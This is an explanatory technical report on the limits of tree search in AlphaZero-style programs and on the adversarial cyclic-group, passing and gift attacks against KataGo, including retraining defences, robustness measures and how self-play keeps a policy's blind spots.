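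The theorem is correct, but it puts no useful limit on how long the search may take to correct a wrong judgement. Coquelin and Munos accept that UCT's regret grows only logarithmically in the long run, but add that the "transitory phase" before this may last very long. On the D-chain, it lasts at least 2^256 (about 10^77) visits under AlphaZero's rule. A program running since the Big Bang at 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero's speed in chess, would have made about 3 × 10^22 visits.

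Coquelin and Munos also tried to improve the guarantee by giving UCT bonuses large enough to be safe in the worst case. This removed the doubly exponential delay, but the modified program divides its visits almost evenly between the options at the root for a time exponential in the depth of the tree, even when one option leads only to wins and the other only to losses. A program this cautious would lose the selectivity that makes tree search work in Go.

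Search in ordinary chess positions also falls well short in practice of what it guarantees in the limit. Ramanujan and colleagues had UCT evaluate its leaves with GNU Chess's scoring formula. This version also converges to perfect play, but with 50,000 visits per move it was only about as strong as a minimax search looking two moves ahead with the same formula. AlphaZero later did far better with a learned policy and value network. Since UCT already had the convergence guarantee, the improvement came from the quality of the networks.

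The theorem also doesn't guarantee steady improvement on the way to the limit. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which UCT's decisions got worse as it searched more. In their harshest games, every wrong move at a critical point loses. As the search goes deeper in these games, the proportion of winning positions becomes nearly the same below good and bad moves, so their average values no longer show which moves are better. Their own theorem about this effect holds even when the leaf evaluations are perfect, but it requires an exploration constant in the thousands for a search of 1,000 visits, which nobody would use. Their experiments are more worrying because the effect appeared in a range of these games.

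*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a different theoretical argument, in which each level of lookahead shrinks the value network's error by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, ten levels would leave about 35 percent of the error. AlphaZero doesn't discount, so a win a hundred turns away counts as much as an immediate one. This means γ is 1, and the argument guarantees no reduction in error until the search reaches the end of the game.

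Near the end of a game, search can correct a network's wrong estimates. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) tested a program for competitive Pokémon battles on 33 late positions with certified values. The values from its search fell within the certified range for every network tried, including one whose estimates without search were outside the range 79 percent of the time. But when the search looked only one turn ahead, its errors tended to follow the network's.

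With a practical search budget, then, whether search helps depends on how many moves it must look ahead before the network judges the position correctly. In most of the Leela puzzles, one move was enough. In the middle of a Go game, the decisive capture may be dozens of moves away. If the value network stays wrong until just before the capture, as KataGo's does in certain lost positions, even a large search may not reach that point in time.

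## The cyclic-group attack on KataGo and larger search budgets

In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a program that steers KataGo into such positions. It beat the strongest KataGo network of that year in most games, even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. The results below are for that network and its predecessors. KataGo's developers have since retrained it on such positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 56 percent of its games against a 2024 network using 65,536 visits.

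### Training an adversary against a frozen network

The program under attack, the victim, had fixed weights. Wang and colleagues could run its network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program could, but they didn't give the attacking program, the adversary, access to the weights. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary trained much as KataGo did, except that it played against the victim instead of itself. It learned only from positions where it was to move, because the aim was to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. Its network started from random weights and was far smaller than the victim's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40.

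The adversary also uses a modified search. An ordinary AlphaZero-style search uses one policy network for both players, which makes sense in self-play but not against an opponent that plays differently. The modified search samples a move from the victim's own policy network at the victim's turns and uses PUCT as usual at the adversary's turns. Suppose a trap fails against a single good reply that the victim's policy almost never plays. An ordinary search could find that reply and reject the trap, but the modified search rarely samples the reply, so it keeps the trap.

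This model of the victim is exact only if the victim plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs a full search for the victim at each of its simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's search budget. To choose one move with 600 visits against a victim that uses 4,096, the adversary would have to simulate about 2.5 million victim visits. Wang and colleagues used the first model, which needs less computation, for most of their experiments.

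A network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it learns little about how to win. The adversary therefore began against an early, weak KataGo network and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the 2022 network playing without search, Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's search budget in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072, requiring the adversary to win 75 percent of its games before each increase.

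### The passing attack

During training, the first adversary played only against victims that did not use search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 network, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took a corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo appeared to have an enormous lead. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

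In 250 such games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

A human player might well pass in the same position, expecting the scattered stones to be removed before the count. But Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's options for human-style play, and it was losing under rules at least as common in its training as any other set.

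A small amount of search is enough to stop this attack. When the victim searched with 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent. With a more compute-intensive model of the victim, the adversary still won 88 percent of games at 8 visits, but only 8 percent at 16. Search is well suited to correcting this mistake because it only has to look two passes ahead to reach the true result.

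Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The passing adversary then lost every game. But the rule hurts KataGo in some standoffs where whoever plays first loses stones and passing is the only safe choice. Another adversary learned to set up those standoffs and beat the protected version, though it lost to the unprotected one.

### How the cyclic attack works on the board

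Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against a victim with the passing rule. The new adversary, which they call the cyclic adversary, exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a large group of connected stones that forms a closed loop, and then captures all of it.

Suppose the adversary plays White. It places a few stones close together in one quarter of the board, and KataGo, as Black, surrounds them with a ring of connected stones. By normal standards, the white stones inside are effectively dead. White then slowly builds a wall around the outside of the ring, so the black stones have white stones on both sides.

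The ring's liberties are now the empty points between it and the white stones inside and outside it. White fills them one by one. Black can still save the ring by connecting it to another black group or by capturing some of the white stones on either side. If Black does neither in time, White fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

Wang and colleagues describe in detail a game in which KataGo, playing Black, used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 percent before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary began the inner group, a square of four stones, and from move 74 it gradually surrounded KataGo's ring. Until the adversary's stone at move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played Go for a few months might find. The ring was then lost, and the game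 went on for another 109 moves.

The loop has to be large. The adversary set one up only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and it won only on those sizes.

Apart from this trick, the adversary plays poorly. One author, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still modelled these human opponents as KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have changed much. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. The adversary can't be winning through general strength, even though it was trained with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

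### Win rates as the victim searches more

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against KataGo at several search budgets, while the adversary itself always used 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's wins |
|--|--|--|--|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
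| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move. A budget of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and is over 16,000 times the adversary's. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits and gained nothing from searching further.

The fall from 97.3 to 82 percent is too large to be chance. The fall from 82 to 72 percent might be, since with 50 games each the 95 percent intervals are roughly 69 to 91 and 58 to 84. The ten-million-visit victim also spread its search over 1,024 parallel threads, against 10 for the million-visit one. More threads tend to weaken a program at a given number of visits, so a single-threaded search of the same size might have done somewhat better.

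The adversary's lower win rate doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo has become better at judging loops. Wang and colleagues give three other possible explanations. The adversary's model of KataGo leaves out KataGo's search, so it becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. More search also moves KataGo's play further from the play the adversary was trained against. Finally, KataGo might build fewer loops for unrelated reasons when it searches more, which they compare to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one.

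The adversary's losses give direct evidence that its model of the victim matters. It lost 9 of its 50 games against the million-visit victim, five of them after making a mistake in a winning position. Wang and colleagues replayed its decision in those five positions with a more realistic model of the victim. The adversary found the right move in two positions when it simulated 10 victim visits at each turn, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. If it had won those five games, it would have scored 46 out of 50. At least some of KataGo's apparent improvement at a million visits therefore came from its opponent's errors.

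A victim can also avoid the trap without recognising it. During the adversary's training, one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks became harder to beat than much stronger ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that it played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, and that some of these happened to save its large groups. They also looked at ten games in which the 1,600-visit victim beat the cyclic adversary. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture the loop. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but mostly with moves that a player with a large lead might make anyway.

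### Testing search on positions where KataGo went wrong

Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by taking positions from games that KataGo had lost and running its search on them with different budgets. The positions were the same at every budget, so the adversary's later play and KataGo's tendency to build loops no longer affected the result.

Ten of the positions came from games between a 1,600-visit victim and an earlier version of the cyclic adversary, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. A strong Go player on the team picked them by hand. Each was the last position from which KataGo could still win if both sides played correctly. He also chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, because many positions offer moves that only delay the decision, such as a threat the opponent must answer.

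The table gives the number of positions in which the search ranked each kind of move first:

| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is zero because the team selected positions that the 1,600-visit search had got wrong. A repeat of the same search might have done slightly better by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise to eight out of ten. This is good evidence that more search improves KataGo's decisions in such positions. The improvement wasn't entirely steady. In one position the search chose a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000.

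These traps were relatively shallow. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of the adversary's wins against the 1,600-visit victim and 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against the ten-million-visit victim. In each game they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance until the fastest possible capture of the loop, including any delaying moves that KataGo actually played. The average was 6.4 moves in the first sample and 8.4 in the second, a statistically significant difference. The adversary had apparently learned to induce the decisive mistake more moves before the capture.

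KataGo can need a lot of search to avoid even a short trap. In six of the games against the 1,600-visit victim, the capture came only three moves after the victim's last chance to prevent it. KataGo found the right move in none of these positions with 5,000 visits, in two with 100,000 and in five with 500,000. In the sixth, it still chose the wrong move with a million visits and needed 2.5 million. For that position, its selective search needed a number of visits comparable to the number of possible three-move sequences, which is about 3.3 million on a board with 150 empty points.

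For the hardest test, Wang and colleagues randomly chose five games that the adversary had won against a million-visit victim. They again found the last position in each game where KataGo could still win, and this time gave it a billion visits, about a hundred times what programs use in typical tournaments against each other. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

This sample is also selective, because every position came from a game in which KataGo had already failed with a million visits. It can't show how often KataGo would lose a whole game with a billion visits, and with that much search it might avoid these positions. But each position was the last one in its game from which KataGo could still win, so the search had fewer moves to look through before the capture than it would have had earlier. If a thousand times more search doesn't help there, a larger budget isn't a practical remedy.

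The two tests are consistent. In the ten earlier positions, the adversary had trained against little search, and a search of half a million visits usually found the trap. In the five later positions, it had trained against as many as 131,072 visits, and its traps had worked against a search of a million visits. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes KataGo more robust but can't make it fully robust at any practical search budget, and the evidence supports both claims.

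As long as the value network rates nearly every continuation as a win for KataGo, the priors decide where most visits go, so even a large number of visits can achieve little. Wang and colleagues don't report the priors of the moves that would have saved KataGo, so nobody can tell from their results how much of the failure came from low priors and how much from wrong leaf evaluations.

### What the network gets wrong about loops

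The value network's error is extreme and lasts a long time. In games the adversary wins, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the adversary captures the loop, when the position may already have been lost for dozens of moves. The research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, similarly describes KataGo as staying confident many moves after it has irreversibly lost. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

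Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop itself causes the error by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed loop and one in which they had opened the loop by changing the colour of a stone or two or moving a stone by one point. They chose changes that did not affect which player was ahead, the best moves or the safety of any group. In some pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

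The team then looked for where in the network the difference arises. A network like KataGo's passes the board through a series of layers, each with 256 channels, and every channel holds one number for each point on the board. Up to layer 25, the numbers for the open and closed rings were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board.

The same channels stood out when the team ran a single closed-ring position through the 2022 network and a later one trained on such positions. They differed less when the ring was safe from capture anyway. They showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken in both positions, so they aren't just responding to any changed stone. But the retrained network begins to diverge from the older one several layers before layer 26, and Wang and colleagues caution that the error may not start at that layer. They didn't alter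 these channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed, so the evidence for the channels' role is still correlational.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, has proposed an explanation for the error, which luigi quotes in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. The explanation involves eyes, which are empty spaces that a group encloses. An opponent can fill the last point of an eye only if doing so captures the group, so a group with two separate eyes is safe. Wu believes the network learns something like a walk along the group in every direction, counting eyes and liberties until it reaches the end. If the group branches like a tree, every direction ends somewhere, so the count is correct. On a large loop the walk never ends, so it counts the same eyes and liberties repeatedly. The network might count twelve or eighteen liberties on a ring that has six.

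Wu estimates that the simple method works on more than 99.9 percent of the data from natural games. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble, and some of the large loops are safe anyway. Training therefore does little to push the network toward a more complicated method, and self-play rarely exposes the mistake.

Wu presents this explanation as a simplification, but it fits the tests with open and closed rings, since opening the ring gives the walk an end. It would also explain why the estimate stays high for so long, because a group that seems to have plenty of liberties looks safe until it has almost none. The activations at layer 26 show that the network responds to the closed loop, but they don't show that it counts anything twice. KataGo's network also receives liberty counts from a hand-written routine, so a plain miscount of liberties is probably not the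 whole problem.

The network's architecture may also contribute to the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a large group has to pass across it step by step. The other Go programs known to be vulnerable also have convolutional networks. The researchers behind the attack tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant points directly. Their project page *Vision transformer* reports that this program, which came close to superhuman strength at 32,768 visits, was still vulnerable to the original attack. Convolution therefore isn't necessary for the weakness, though it might make the wrong method easier to learn. The scarcity of large loops in the training games would affect either architecture.

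### Other Go programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These rates are lower than its win rates against KataGo, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it kept predicting the wrong moves.

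Human players have had much more success with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo unconnected with the team. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would almost certainly let a professional beat any opponent. KataGo and Leela Zero both lost to him when using 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

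Pelrine's win over Leela Zero suggests that the adversary's low win rate there was due more to the adversary's habits than to Leela evaluating cyclic groups well. The adversary had trained against KataGo's style of play, and a different program may answer its preparatory moves differently and spoil the trap by accident, whereas a human can adjust the plan during the game. A couple of years before the attack, Wu had also found that the networks of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had serious trouble evaluating cyclic groups. Wang and colleagues learned of this only after training their adversary, and before the attack nobody had shown that a player could exploit the weakness consistently.

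A separate project at DeepMind attacked AlphaZero with a similar method. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that once one player's strategy is fixed, a two-player game becomes a single-agent problem. The strategy that does best against that fixed opponent is called a best response. Their program looks for one by tree search and, like Wang and colleagues' adversary, uses the opponent's own policy to generate the opponent's moves.

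They first checked the method on games small enough to calculate the exact best response. Against an opponent that moves at random, it usually achieved at least 95 percent of the best possible result. For a game as large as Go, the method can give only a lower bound on how badly a program could lose, because a better attacker might exist. The win rates against KataGo, including the 72 percent at ten million visits, are also lower bounds.

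Wang and colleagues report that DeepMind's attack in Go won 90 percent of its games against a replica of AlphaZero without search and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits per move. Nobody has tested that replica against humans or KataGo. From its results against other programs, Wang and colleagues estimate that at 800 visits it plays between the level of a strong professional and slightly above the best humans. The KataGo versions they attacked were much stronger and searched far more. The DeepMind result makes it less likely that KataGo is an isolated case, but the win rates don't show whether the replica lost because of cyclic groups or some other weakness.

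## Retraining KataGo against the attack, and the attacks that followed

If more search can't reliably keep KataGo out of the trap, the alternative is to repair the network, which gives the search better priors and leaf evaluations. The simplest repair is to train the network on positions it gets wrong, which KataGo's developers began to do in December 2022. This training stopped the original cyclic adversary, but researchers who resumed the adversary's training found new variants that worked. Two other repairs failed in much the same way.

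### Training on chosen positions

Large loops are rare in self-play, so Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. Tseng and colleagues put this share at 0.08 percent in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online Go players found other kinds of cyclic positions.

The retraining worked well against the adversary it targeted. Playing without search, the May 2023 KataGo network beat the original cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1 percent), according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website. The 2022 network had lost every such game.

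The team then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps, this time against the May 2023 network. Afterward, it won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 (17.5 percent) at 100,000. It still won by capturing a loop, but the loop was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

By December 2023, KataGo had undergone more than three times as much of this retraining. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary again, and the new version, which they call the continuous adversary, won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. It nearly always built the same shape inside the loop, whereas the original adversary had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the retraining left fewer variants that worked.

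In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attack to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 percent to 3 percent. But when Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the May 2023 adversary against the May 2024 network, the adversary won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics chip), compared with their estimate of about 41,500 for KataGo's own training. KataGo never used more than 1,024 visits during the fine-tuning, and the adversary was still improving when they stopped.

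They call this one the big adversary because it gets KataGo to build a larger, oblong loop. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, describes one of its wins against KataGo at 65,536 visits. The adversary had developed its inner group by move 63 and began surrounding KataGo's stones in earnest around move 129. KataGo made the losing move at move 198, when it closed its own loop. The adversary captured the loop 35 moves later, after KataGo had tried and failed to escape.

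Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned to play this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The continuous attack was harder to copy, and he needed more than 20 attempts to win with it at 512 visits. He succeeded only after disguising his last threat against the loop as an ordinary capture elsewhere.

### The gift attack

The team also looked for weaknesses unrelated to loops. They took an early version of the adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Training it took 6 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

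The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. KataGo adds a stone to a single stone of its own, and the adversary captures both with one stone. KataGo would normally recapture immediately, but the rule forbids this because it would restore the position from before KataGo added its stone. The adversary then completes a second eye, which saves a group that was almost certain to die.

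In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It first offered a gift of two stones at move 206, when this did no harm, and then repeated the mistake several times. A gift at move 344 revived one of the adversary's dead groups, and another at move 366 revived a second group and decided the game. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would gain nothing even without superko.

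Retraining on loops probably didn't cause this weakness. When Wu examined older KataGo networks, he found that they misjudged the same positions.

Search corrects this mistake much more easily than the mistake about loops. Searching only a few moves past the gift reveals the damage, while a loop can be lost dozens of moves before it is captured. The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine carried out the attack by hand against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. He and his colleagues think the attack requires KataGo to search the gift enough to prefer it but not enough to find what follows, which becomes harder to arrange as the search grows.

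Retraining also fixed the weakness, at least against this adversary. After Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training data, the adversary lost all 200 games it played against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picked positions can cover only known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to automate the process, starting with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off. They then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved KataGo until it won most of its games or used up its computing budget. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary, a far larger share than in Wu's retraining, and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill.

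With 16 or more visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier adversaries. At 256 visits, it soon won more than 95 percent of these games but rarely all of them, even though the adversaries play badly apart from their one trick.

The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total and the nine attacks took 5,114. The compute needed to find attacks limited how much KataGo could learn. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary never became much of a threat to a KataGo with 16 or more visits, so the next defence had only a weak attack to learn from.

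The ninth adversary, which trained against the final version of KataGo, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Training it and all the earlier adversaries took 26 percent of the computation used to train that version. The ninth adversary also won 36 percent of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's official December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The two separate retraining efforts evidently left some of the same weaknesses in place.

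The ninth adversary had trained against every intermediate version of KataGo, an advantage most attackers wouldn't have. To test what an attacker could do with only the finished network, Tseng and colleagues took the same early adversary that had led to the gift attack and trained it against the final version. The result was another cyclic attack, which won 81 percent of games at 512 visits and required less than 5 percent of the computation used to train and defend KataGo.

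The atari adversary is named for the Go term for a group with one liberty left, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. KataGo could save its loop by capturing any of several such groups. Instead, it answers a threat to split the loop by filling the loop's own last liberty, and the adversary captures everything on the next move. The atari adversary won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Another new adversary, called the stall adversary because it passes on its first few turns, won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

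The adversaries used 600 visits per move against KataGo's 512, but the gift, atari and stall adversaries did not need the extra search to win. They still won between 55 and 91 percent of their games with 64 visits, and between 13 and 29 percent with no search at all.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The team's third defence was a vision transformer. They kept KataGo's inputs, output heads and self-play training but replaced the convolutional layers with 16 transformer layers. Training took 563 GPU-days. They estimate its Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just under the highest any human had reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

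The original cyclic adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against this program at 512 visits. *Vision transformer* reports that a fine-tuned version won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, and that Pelrine also beat the program by hand at that setting. These results show that the weakness exists in a transformer, but the fine-tuned attack used a lot of compute relative to its victim, with the fine-tuning alone taking 409 GPU-days.

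The program also misjudged loops on small boards, where they should be easier to analyse, so the difficulty of analysing a large loop with only 16 layers may not fully explain its errors. Tseng and colleagues built an 11-by-11 position that Black is winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent. More search also helped: at 2,048 visits, the program gave White only a 6.5 percent chance in the position with the loop. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

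A small convolutional network trained in the same way for comparison became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given playing strength. In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training and tended to grow as the network got stronger.

A network that mixes the two designs has done better, though in an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained a ten-block version and a purely convolutional network of the same depth on a million games between strong human players. Both networks then played the original cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a loop, 30 games from each. The adversary won 70.4 percent of its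 games against the convolutional network and 23.9 percent against ResTNet.

Both networks were trained on the same games, so this is good evidence that the architecture helped. But Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against ResTNet. KataGo's May 2023 network also did very well against the original adversary, but then lost nearly half its games at 4,096 visits to a fine-tuned version.

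A shortage of large loops in the training data may be enough to cause the weakness, whoever played the games. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore unfamiliar strategies. But the convolutional network that lost 70 percent of its games in their experiment had learned from human games. Some of its losses may reflect the general weakness of a small network, but it also misjudged which stones in the loops would survive.

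### Three measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose three ways to measure whether a defence has worked. One is human-robustness, which means that a program doesn't lose through mistakes a competent human would avoid. They imagine an observer who knows where the program will go wrong and asks a human without the benefit of hindsight to take over at those moments. The program fails if the human would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. All the defended networks fail this test. In the main cyclic attacks, even an amateur could save the loop by capturing the adversary's stones inside it in time.

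Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program in a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the program does. For a share of one half, this can't exceed the computation used to train the program, because a copy of the program would win half the games. Experiments can only set an upper limit on it, since somebody may find an attack that takes less computation to train.

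Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this rate with a baseline in which the program plays a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. If an adversary's win rate falls more slowly than the copy's, the program needs more search to overcome the attack than to overcome an equally skilled opponent.

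The table gives the adversaries' win rates at three search budgets, where Tseng and colleagues report them. The computation listed for each adversary includes the training of any earlier adversaries it started from. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original attack took 10 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, less than the 14 percent reported in the earlier work.

| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the victim's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
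|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Stall | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
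| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The strongest adversaries stay above the baseline, so none of the defended networks has strong inference-compute robustness. The gift and atari adversaries quickly become less effective as search increases, so extra search is an efficient defense against them.

The difference is clearer in odds, meaning an adversary's wins divided by its losses. From the win rates above, each doubling of KataGo's search between 4,096 and 65,536 visits cut the odds by about 19 percent for the big adversary, 16 percent for the ninth and 33 percent for the continuous one. Between 512 and 4,096 visits, each doubling cut the odds of the atari and stall adversaries by about 80 percent. KataGo's training website estimates that doubling its speed adds around 150 to 250 Elo points, which would cut an ordinary opponent's odds by 58 to 76 percent. That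 estimate comes from games with several hundred visits per move, and doublings probably add less in longer searches. Even so, the gap between the first three adversaries and an ordinary opponent is large.

The original adversary's odds of beating the 2022 network fell by about 23 percent with each doubling of visits between 4,096 and a million. So retraining lowered the win rates of the strongest adversaries without clearly making extra search more effective against them. These figures are rough because they come from different ranges of search and some samples are small.

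### What retraining achieved

Retraining reliably defeats any fixed attack with little compute. It also makes attacking harder for anyone who can't build on earlier attacks. Tseng and colleagues trained the atari adversary for 1,401 GPU-days, including the training of its starting point, and its progress stalled while it was still losing nearly every game at 4,096 visits. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, and once it had found the cyclic attack, it quickly learned to beat the 2022 network at high visit counts.

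At low visit counts, however, the retrained network was no harder to beat. After 500 GPU-days of training, the atari adversary was winning more than 60 percent of its games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the 2022 network. The atari adversary's progress later stalled, but this doesn't prove that the defence would hold. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against large searches, and the ninth adversary shows that such strategies still exist.

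The nine rounds also made KataGo somewhat weaker overall. At 4,096 visits, the final version is about 107 Elo points below the 2022 network, though still far stronger than any human.

Tseng and colleagues see some hope because defending against a known attack takes little compute. If generating new attacks took much less compute than it does now, researchers might be able to collect enough of them to cover all the ones that matter. The main reason for doubt is that what KataGo learns from one attack helps little against the next. From round to round, the adversaries mostly changed the size and position of the loop and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can stop one version can stop nearly all of them, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately, and nobody knows how many remain. Tseng and colleagues also suggest continually updating the program while it is under attack, so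 that the adversary has no fixed opponent to study.

### KataGo's networks since May 2024

The May 2024 network is the latest KataGo network with a known result against a freshly trained adversary, but it wasn't the strongest available at the time. On 2 May 2024, KataGo's developers uploaded the first of a series of larger networks called b28. Tseng and colleagues didn't test these because their modified version of KataGo couldn't run them without further engineering work.

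KataGo's developers have since added a still larger convolutional network, in April 2026, and made the first official release with support for transformers, on 29 July, according to the update log on KataGo's training website. In late August they began switching self-play to transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models. The latest network listed on the site has trained on about 6.5 billion positions, about 50% more than the May 2024 network.

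The log contains no test of cyclic groups, and no such test of the b28 or transformer networks appears to have been published elsewhere. The new networks may well evaluate cyclic groups better, given the ResTNet results and the extra training. But the vision transformer was vulnerable too, and every retrained KataGo network that the team attacked lost to an adversary trained against it. Beating the old adversaries would therefore be only weak evidence that the new networks are robust, and a proper test would require training a new adversary against them.

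## How training on its own search preserves a policy's blind spots

KataGo's developers had to add cyclic positions to its training games by hand because ordinary self-play rarely produces them. Even over millions of self-play games, the same network chooses every move, so gaps in its judgement also leave gaps in its training data. The program may reach a position repeatedly without examining the right move, or it may never reach the position.

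### How a neglected move disappears

Suppose a program searches with 800 visits per move, as AlphaZero did in training, and c is 1.5. The favourite has a prior of 0.6 and leads every other move by 0.2 in value. (For a move with no visits, this is the lead over its assumed value.) The PUCT formula then gives the other moves very few visits:

| Prior | Visits out of 800 | Share in the policy target |
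|--|--|--|
| 5% | 9 | 1.1% |
| 2% | 3 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

The cutoff is a prior of about 0.5 percent. A move below it gets no visits, so its entry in the policy target is zero. Training on that target lowers the move's prior, which makes the next search even less likely to reach it. Moves above the cutoff decline too, because each one's share of the visits is less than a quarter of its prior. If the network copied every target exactly, a move that began with a prior of 5 percent would get nine visits in the first round of training, one or two in the second and none in the third.

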